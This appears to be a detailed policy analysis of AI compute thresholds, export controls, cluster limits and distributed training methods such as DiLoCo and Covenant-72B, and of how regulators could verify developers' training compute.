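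Epoch AI has found a similar reversal at the frontier, estimating in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally weaker model. It attributed this to OpenAI putting more effort into the later phases of training, and expected it to be temporary. The example shows that compute is a poor way to rank two leading models released six months apart, but the laws do not use it for that.

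Heim and Koessler defend compute as a first filter, arguing that regulators need a cheap way to decide which models deserve a closer look and that the alternatives are worse at this stage. A developer can't easily make its compute look smaller by training the model to hide what it can do. Heim and Koessler think crossing the threshold should lead to notification and tests, and that the test results should determine which precautions a developer must take.

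Using a compute threshold as a first filter, followed by tests, is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch harmless models. A provider can tell the regulator that its model turned out to be unremarkable, and the regulator can exempt it. The filter is a much weaker answer to the complaint that thresholds miss dangerous models, because a model below the threshold doesn't get the tests. This second complaint matters more as distillation and long reasoning improve small models.

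The laws also differ in how closely they follow Heim and Koessler's advice. Executive Order 14110 came close, since crossing its threshold mainly triggered reporting requirements. In the EU, a provider above the threshold has the full set of duties until the Commission accepts its arguments against the classification. The European threshold is therefore more a default classification than a first filter, and its mistakes place a greater burden on providers.

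The European Commission can individually designate models that the compute threshold misses, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists that it appointed in June 2026. The criteria in the Act include test results, the number of users and the quality of the training data, so a capable distilled model could qualify. But this system is new, and for now the EU still relies mainly on the threshold of 10^25 operations. The Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* shows that in November the panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations, cyber risk and loss of control should cover. According to LexisNexis, the Commission had also moved work on the systemic-risk criteria down its list of priorities for 2026.

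### Whether anyone can check the number

A threshold is of little use if developers can misreport their compute without being caught. The EU system relies heavily on what providers declare. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which three policy organisations, supported by researchers including Stuart Russell, asked EU leaders to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those on compute.

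The Commission has some means of checking a provider's compute figure. It can demand documents and fine the provider for incorrect or misleading answers. It first used its power to request information on 29 August 2026, asking about safety and security and about training data, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If the answers are insufficient, it can run its own evaluation of the model, but this would measure the model's capabilities, not the number of operations used to train it. To check the compute figure, the Commission would need training logs, GPU records or cloud bills.

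To estimate training compute from GPU-hours, an outsider must guess how efficiently the GPUs ran, and offloading makes that guess harder. Ordinary large runs usually reach 20% to 60% of peak throughput, but one offloaded run in the MegaTrain comparison reached only 3%. An investigator who assumed 40% would overestimate that run's compute by a factor of about 13. An overestimate would at least prompt questions rather than let a run go unexamined, and the developer could correct it by providing the number of parameters and training tokens. Detecting a developer who never notifies the authorities is harder, and depends on how large and visible the cluster is.

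### Changing the number

Raising the EU threshold would be simple and would relieve companies well behind the frontier, but regulators would soon have to raise it again. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10^26. Raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP would therefore exclude only about half of the models. The paper also forecasts that the number of new models above each threshold will grow every year.

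As computation gets cheaper, more companies can afford training runs that exceed a fixed compute threshold. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. If the price of an operation keeps halving every two years, the same run will cost less than $2 million in 2028. A threshold that once covered only a few wealthy companies will by then cover many ordinary ones, even if nobody uses offloading.

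A relative threshold would rise as the largest training runs grow. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would newly cover 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, few enough for a regulator to realistically examine. Hooker prefers thresholds that adjust as the field changes.

A developer can't plan around a compute threshold that depends on another developer's training run, especially if that run is secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing a new fixed figure each year. California has taken a step towards this with SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend by January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. The legislature would still have to act on the advice.

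A more serious drawback of a rising threshold is that it can stop covering models that are still dangerous. If a model trained with 10^26 FLOP can help someone attack a power grid, it can still do so after a competitor trains a model ten times as large. Raising the threshold makes sense only if regulators have another way to keep track of the models that drop below it.

### Testing capabilities instead

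An alternative is to regulate models by what they can do. Rules based on capability tests could cover a distilled model that took little compute to train and exempt a large model that turned out to be mediocre. The Commission can add benchmarks to its criteria for systemic risk, and it already invites providers to use test scores when they contest the presumption.

Tests of a model's abilities are much less useful before training, which is when compute is most useful as a measure. A developer can forecast scores, but the forecast may miss unexpected abilities. After training, scores depend on how thoroughly the tester works. A model that fails a task with a simple prompt may succeed when given tools and time to reason, and a developer who wants a low score has little incentive to test it that way. Benchmarks also go out of date quickly as models reach the maximum score.

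There are far too many models for a regulator to examine closely, so even a system based on capabilities needs an easy way to choose which ones to test. A workable system would use training compute to decide which developers must notify the regulator before training, then use tests to decide which duties apply. Smaller models that are popular or distilled from a frontier model would get a quick screening test. The EU's law already allows most of this, but the Commission would have to specify the tests and more readily use its power to designate models.

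### Rules based on the developer

Other proposals would regulate companies rather than individual models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that laws should apply to the largest AI developers, for instance those that spend more than a certain amount on research and development. They argue that the risks come from how a company works as a whole, including what it does with models it never releases. A company-level rule also doesn't depend on how much compute each model took to train.

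SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act add a revenue test to a compute threshold. The revenue test protects small companies and is easy to check from financial accounts. But revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, and it arrives late, because a new company typically raises money and trains a model before it starts selling it.

Heim and Koessler estimate that training a model with 10^26 operations costs about $70 million, a seventh of the revenue that would make its developer "large" in California. A start-up with a billion dollars from investors and no customers could afford several such runs. Under SB 53, it would still have to report serious incidents, but it would not have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, raised billions of dollars within about a year without selling a product, but it is not publicly known whether it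 has trained a model of this size.

xAI illustrates how quickly a newcomer can reach the frontier. The company was less than two years old when it released Grok-3, the first model in Epoch AI's data above 10^26 FLOP. SB 53 counts the revenue of a developer's affiliates, so a young company with a rich parent or sister company can still qualify as large. An independent one would not until its sales caught up.

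A test based on spending would work better for this case. The first version of New York's RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models, which would cover a well-funded start-up whether or not it had customers. As computation became cheaper, developers could train with more operations without reaching a fixed dollar figure, so legislators would have to lower the figure from time to time. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, covers more developers as prices fall. A sensible law could apply its stricter duties to any developer that exceeds either the revenue threshold or a spending threshold. Small research groups, including those that use offloading to train models on a single server, would remain exempt because their revenue and spending are far below these amounts.

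## Thresholds on chips and clusters

Regulators can also set thresholds for hardware. Some apply to clusters, which are groups of connected computers, and others to the sale or rental of chips. Regulators can apply these thresholds before anyone trains a model, without needing to know which model the owner plans to train. The thresholds are usually based on speed, measured in FLOP/s, rather than the total number of operations.

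### Limits on clusters

US Executive Order 14110 required companies to report clusters with a capacity above 10^20 operations per second and network links faster than 100 Gbit/s. It counted only machines in the same data centre. The requirement lapsed with the order in January 2025. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) argues that the requirement still showed governments can administer such reporting, although nobody has tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to mislead the government.

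An NVIDIA H100 has a peak rate of about 10^15 FLOP/s, so the cluster threshold was equivalent to about 100,000 H100s. At 40% of peak, that many GPUs perform 10^26 operations in 29 days. A developer who took 90 days would have needed only about 32,000 GPUs, and would have had to report the model but not the cluster.

Most of the limits in proposed international agreements are lower. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling frontier AI through hardware. Four focus on checking compliance and leave the thresholds open. The other four are *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al.), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al.), *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre), and a plan for a global "pause button" (Al Ramiah et al.). In the table, the H100 counts in brackets are for chips running at peak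 speed.

| Proposal | Clusters to monitor or license | Clusters to ban | Training runs to monitor or license | Training runs to ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No figure | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^17 FLOP/s (100 H100s) | 10^19 FLOP/s (10,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Aguirre | 10^18 FLOP/s (1,000 H100s) | 10^20 FLOP/s (100,000 H100s) | 10^25 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
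| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | No figure | No figure | 10^25 FLOP |

The cluster limits help enforce the limits on training runs. At 40% of peak performance, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the 10^24 FLOP at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Under Miotti and colleagues' plan, even the largest permitted cluster would take about eight years to reach the banned total. If a training run has to take place in one cluster, a regulator who knows about every large cluster knows where every large run could happen.

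### Export controls on chips and memory

Export controls apply to the chips themselves. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), until November 2026 exporters needed a US licence to send advanced GPUs to about 40 countries. They also needed one to supply companies headquartered in China and certain other restricted countries, wherever the chips were going.

On 16 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export control agency, released a rule that adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil to the list of countries. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt from the new requirement if their suppliers report the shipments. The rule took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

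The rule also covers rented computing power. BIS (2026) says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on chip shipments. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide restricted companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" (TPP) (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

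A chip's TPP is its peak rate in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. The threshold is therefore equivalent to about 750 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) gives the same figure and attributes it to TechCrunch. Running at 40% of their peak rate, 750 H100s would take about a year to reach 10^25 FLOP.

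Unlike the lapsed reporting requirement, this threshold can apply to several data centres together. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), "linked" data centres include sites that share resources, balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that train one model together probably fit this description even if they rarely exchange data, though BIS could interpret it more narrowly. The rule also applies when a customer trains models on behalf of a restricted company.

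The rule doesn't ban these sales or rentals, and BIS will consider licence applications case by case. The rule also formally ends the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that this removes a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips and a control on exporting the parameters of certain models.

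The US has separately controlled exports of high-bandwidth memory since December 2024. The control is based on the memory's bandwidth per square millimetre, not its capacity, and it doesn't cover ordinary host memory. The new data-centre rule leaves out high-bandwidth memory, and the export control does not appear to have changed.

Offloading lets a developer use host memory in place of some high-bandwidth memory, but it can't make a GPU read its own memory faster. A country that could not obtain high-bandwidth memory would still struggle to build competitive AI chips, however much host memory it had.

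### Memory savings and fast links

All these rules assume that training a large model takes many advanced chips. Cluster limits also assume that the chips must be close together and linked by fast connections, which makes them easier to find. Both assumptions have been largely true. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) notes that developers have usually trained large models in a single data centre, and that the largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 households.

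Partitioning and offloading do not weaken these assumptions, because partitioning works best over fast links and offloading does not reduce the number of GPUs needed to finish a large run. A 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs 3,200 H100s, which have a combined peak rate of 3.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s. A single cluster of that size would be far above the level at which each of the three proposals with cluster limits would require monitoring or a licence.

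Low-communication training lets groups of GPUs work far apart over slower connections. This weakens the assumption that the chips have to be in one place, but the number of operations stays roughly the same.

### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method of this kind is DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, describe it before presenting their own version. It has five steps:

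1. Every site starts with the same parameters and gets a different part of the training data.
2. Each site trains by itself for H steps, using an ordinary optimizer such as Adam.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The researchers call the result an outer gradient.
4. The sites exchange their outer gradients and average them.
5. A second optimizer uses the average to update the shared parameters, and every site begins the next round from there.

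With M sites, the average in step 4 is:

Δ = (1/M) × the sum over all sites of (starting parameters − new parameters)

Suppose two sites start a round with a parameter at 1.00 and end it at 0.90 and 0.94. The parameter fell by 0.10 and 0.06, an average of 0.08. Subtracting this average from the starting value gives 0.92, which is also the average of the two new values. DiLoCo instead uses an optimizer with momentum, whose updates also depend on earlier rounds. If the parameter fell in those rounds too, the optimizer moves it below 0.92. Using momentum produced much better models than simple averaging did.

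The sites exchange data once every H steps instead of every step, which cuts total traffic by a factor of H. Kryś and colleagues give an example in which each step takes 4 seconds and each exchange takes 60 seconds. The GPUs compute for 4 of every 64 seconds (6.25% of the time) if the sites exchange data after every step, and for 2,000 of every 2,060 seconds (97%) if they do so every 500 steps.

However, the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges. Each site's update then fits its own copy better than the shared model, so averaging the updates can lose some of the progress.

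A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also reduces the peak load on the network. In the original method, all sites send their whole models at once and then leave the network idle until the next exchange. Streaming DiLoCo splits the model into fragments that the sites exchange at different times while they continue training.

### What each site has to hold

Between exchanges, each site runs its forward and backward passes by itself, so it must hold a full copy of the model states, which it can partition among its own GPUs. Several sites could share one copy, with each holding some of the layers, but they would have to exchange activations during every step, which would bring back much of the communication DiLoCo avoids.

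DiLoCo therefore gives up part of the saving from partitioning. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 70-billion-parameter model needs 1.1 TB at every site. Ten sites need 11 TB, ten times as much as one fully sharded cluster. Each site also has to keep a copy of the parameters from the start of the round so it can calculate how much they changed by the end.

Offloading could reduce the GPU memory each site needs by moving some of this data to host memory. But a site with few GPUs would still process little text between exchanges, so it would contribute little to a large run.

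### Covenant-72B

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public run of this kind. Participants trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with suitable hardware could join without approval, and a blockchain-based system rewarded useful contributions. A validator judged each update by how much it reduced the model's error on sample text.

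At least 70 participants joined the run, with an average of 17 and a maximum of 20 contributing to each round. Each was expected to have at least eight B200 GPUs, NVIDIA data-centre chips that are faster than the H100. A typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' 2024 survey could use only four older GPUs. Eight B200s have a slightly higher peak speed than 16 H100s, so even a single participant would have been subject to monitoring under Scher and colleagues' proposal.

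In each round, participants trained separately for 30 steps, which took about 20 minutes. Exchanging and applying updates took another 70 seconds on average, so the GPUs spent about 94.5% of the time on training.

The exchange was this short because participants compressed their updates. From each block of 4,096 numbers, they sent only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This takes 896 bits, 146 times fewer than the 131,072 bits needed to send the whole block in 32-bit form. Each participant saved what it had left out and added most of it to the next round's update.

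Covenant-72B also used both of the memory-saving methods described earlier. Each participant partitioned the model states among its own GPUs with FSDP. The GPUs needed Adam's optimizer states only while training, and the saved remainder from earlier updates only while preparing a new update, so the software kept whichever was not in use outside GPU memory. This is evidence of offloading in pre-training, though in a mild form, because the transfers took place once per round instead of in every step.

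Covenant-72B did about as well as Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Llama 2, and 80.6% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, compared with 84.3%. Llama 2 had trained on nearly twice as many tokens, but Covenant-72B may have had better data. To measure how much the method itself lowers quality, someone would have to train the same model on the same data in one cluster.

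### Decoupled DiLoCo

Google designed Decoupled DiLoCo, its newest version of the method, to make training more reliable. In ordinary large-scale training, all the GPUs or similar chips have to finish a step before any can start the next, so one broken chip can stop thousands of others. In Decoupled DiLoCo, each group of chips continues training without waiting for the rest. A central program running on CPUs collects fragments of the model from the groups that are ready, combines them in a weighted average and sends back the result. Groups that have processed more text, especially in fewer steps, get more weight.

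Douillard and colleagues simulated clusters in which each chip fails about once a year. With 1.2 million chips, one fails every 26 seconds on average. The simulated cluster did useful work 88% of the time when its chips were divided into eight independent groups, compared with 58% under ordinary data parallelism that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The real experiments used only about a thousand chips.

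The researchers trained 5-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens under these simulated failures. Decoupled DiLoCo and data parallelism had nearly the same average scores, with 69.8 and 69.7 on text tests and 58.6 and 59.4 on image tests. They also trained models of up to 9 billion parameters on less text, again with similar results.

Each group copies its updated model to host memory after every step. The central program can then collect fragments from there without storing an extra copy in high-bandwidth memory.

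### Distance from the frontier

The table compares the training compute of these runs, calculated as six operations per parameter per token. It also includes INTELLECT-1, an earlier internet-based run that Lidin and colleagues use for comparison, and Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3.

| Model or test | Parameters | Tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Relative to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled DiLoCo, largest test by compute | 5 billion | 1 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | 0.3% |
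| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 0.6% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 5% |
| Grok-3 | Not published | Not published | 4.6 × 10^26 | 46 times |

Grok-3 came out about a year before Covenant-72B, which was trained over the internet, and used almost a thousand times as much compute. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, another internet-trained model, whose technical report appeared 15 months earlier. In Epoch AI's main scenario, the compute used in the largest runs grows nearly sevenfold over 15 months. Two internet-based runs are too few to establish a trend, but they do not suggest that internet-based training is catching up.

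### Distributed and decentralised training

Large companies can also use low-communication methods to connect their own data centres. Kryś and colleagues call this distributed training, in which one organisation coordinates computers in several distant places. In decentralised training, a community provides the computers and no central organisation coordinates the work. Both can use the same algorithms, but they pose different problems for regulators.

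Frontier companies already distribute training across several data centres. OpenAI did so for GPT-4.5 and Google for Gemini 1.5, though neither has said how far apart the sites were. One reason is that enough electricity can be easier to find at several sites than at one. A threshold that counts each data centre separately could therefore understate the computing power behind a single model, even if the company isn't trying to evade the threshold. But a regulator still knows which company to ask, and the individual sites are usually large.

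Decentralised training may leave no one clearly responsible. Kryś and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no project had become fully decentralised, and Covenant-72B doesn't seem to have done so either. Strangers supplied the GPUs, but the project relied on a validator. The project's developers chose the model and data and adjusted the settings during training, so a regulator could have asked them about the model.

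Kryś and colleagues describe several risks:

- More people could obtain powerful models, particularly if companies stop publishing the parameters of theirs.
- Authorities might be unable to stop a dangerous training run or model if no single operator can switch it off.
- Developers could divide a run so that no cloud company sees the whole of it, which the researchers call compute structuring.
- Regulators might find it harder to detect large training runs at all.

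Kryś and colleagues also see benefits in decentralised training. Collectively owned models could reduce the power of a few large companies. Hospitals, companies or governments could help train a model on private data without handing the data over, which might make international projects easier. The researchers take no position on whether decentralised training is good overall. They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if it remains far behind the frontier and society develops adequate defences.

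A law based on total operations counts them wherever they take place, so spreading a training run across many sites does not move it below the threshold. Hyperdimensional's 2024 essay *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* is therefore too broad in arguing that such training could make compute thresholds ineffective. Its point about checks by individual data centres is stronger, because each may host only a small part of a run.

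The essay also expressed doubt that training would work across data centres with different owners or different kinds of chips. Since then, different owners have trained a model together, Covenant-72B, and Google has combined two generations of its chips in one small run, though neither run was close to frontier scale.

### Why export controls still matter

Low-communication training lets developers spread their chips across more sites but does not reduce the number they need. This is the main reason Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain important. A country with a tenth as many advanced chips has about a tenth as much computing power, however many buildings the chips are spread across.

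They also expect the largest companies to keep their lead. These companies can adopt any useful method that decentralised projects invent, and they can afford high-bandwidth memory, which often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips. Kryś and colleagues suggest that export controls could also focus more on the networking equipment inside servers and on how quickly GPUs can access their memory.

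This argument supports limits on chip supply more than limits on clusters. If a government restricts the number of advanced chips in a country, connecting them differently does not add any. If it only requires owners to register large clusters, how the chips are connected matters a great deal. The US rule on linked data centres partly addresses this by adding up computing power across sites, but it applies only to customers from restricted countries.

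### What regulators could verify

Cloud companies already collect much of the information that regulators would need. For billing and maintenance, they record which chips a customer uses, for how long, how the network connects them and how much power they draw. Ansari rates monitoring based on these records as possible today, although it misses computers that developers own and does not combine records from different providers.

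Chip-hours give an upper limit on training compute even if nobody knows how efficiently the chips ran. A customer who used a million H100-hours cannot have performed more than about 3.6 × 10^24 operations on 16-bit numbers. For 8-bit numbers, the limit is about twice as high. Both limits still hold with offloading, which may push actual compute far below them.

Software can also distinguish AI training from other work. In tests that Ansari cites, it identified training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model from measurements such as power consumption and network traffic. Those tests assumed cooperative customers, and accuracy falls when several providers each handle part of a run.

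Seferis and Fist (2026) argue in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that regulators could detect divided training runs by combining information from several providers. Providers would have to identify their customers and report large jobs to one another or to a central authority. Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten cloud companies can support frontier training and that developers want to finish within about 18 months. They consider a system good enough if it forces a developer training in secret to take three years or more, because frontier models would have advanced by then.

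Providers already have most of the necessary data, but no authority collects it in this way. Seferis and Fist see the main obstacle as political, since the US, the EU and China would need to cooperate. Their method would also provide little information about a developer who uses only its own hardware.

A chip registry would address this by recording where each advanced chip is and who owns it. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include one. A registry could show an owner's total computing power, even if it is spread over many sites, but not what the chips are used for.

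Only a few companies make the necessary parts, so regulators could track new chips from the factory. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three companies make high-bandwidth memory. Existing chips are harder to trace. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but this does not always reveal where the chips are. Governments are starting to collect more information. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, The Vanguard USA reports.

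Inspectors could check whether a registry is accurate, and seven of the eight proposals would send them to data centres. They could count the chips, measure power and network traffic, and have a developer repeat part of a declared training run to see whether the results match. These checks can verify a lot, but only at sites that inspectors know about.

Koopmanschap and Barten identify this as the weakest part of the proposed agreements. They estimate that satellites can find most facilities with at least 10,000 H100s, largely by their cooling equipment, if no one has tried to hide them. This estimate relies on a single study. The proposals in the earlier table would require monitoring or licences at only 16 to 1,000 H100s, where regulators would have to rely mainly on chip registries, company records and whistleblowers.

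Chips could eventually count the operations they perform. This would help with low-communication training because the count would not depend on where the chips are. The H100 already has counters that record operations, but NVIDIA did not design them to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure system, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had it.

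### Counting memory as well as speed

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) finds that distributed training can weaken cluster limits, though at considerable cost. It recommends that governments register clusters by accelerator memory as well as speed.

Regulators could count memory because each site in a low-communication run normally has to hold a full copy of the model. But a memory threshold would be more vulnerable to memory-efficient training than a threshold on operations would be. As developers find ways to store the model states in fewer bytes, regulators would have to lower the threshold to keep covering the same models.

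A rule that counted only accelerator memory would also miss model states in host memory. In MegaTrain's largest test, the model states took up about ten times the GPU's memory. Regulators could count host memory only in servers that contain AI chips, which would exclude the many ordinary servers that also have a lot of memory. Counting disks would be less useful, because a typical AI server already has tens of terabytes of disk space, enough for the model states of a trillion-parameter model.
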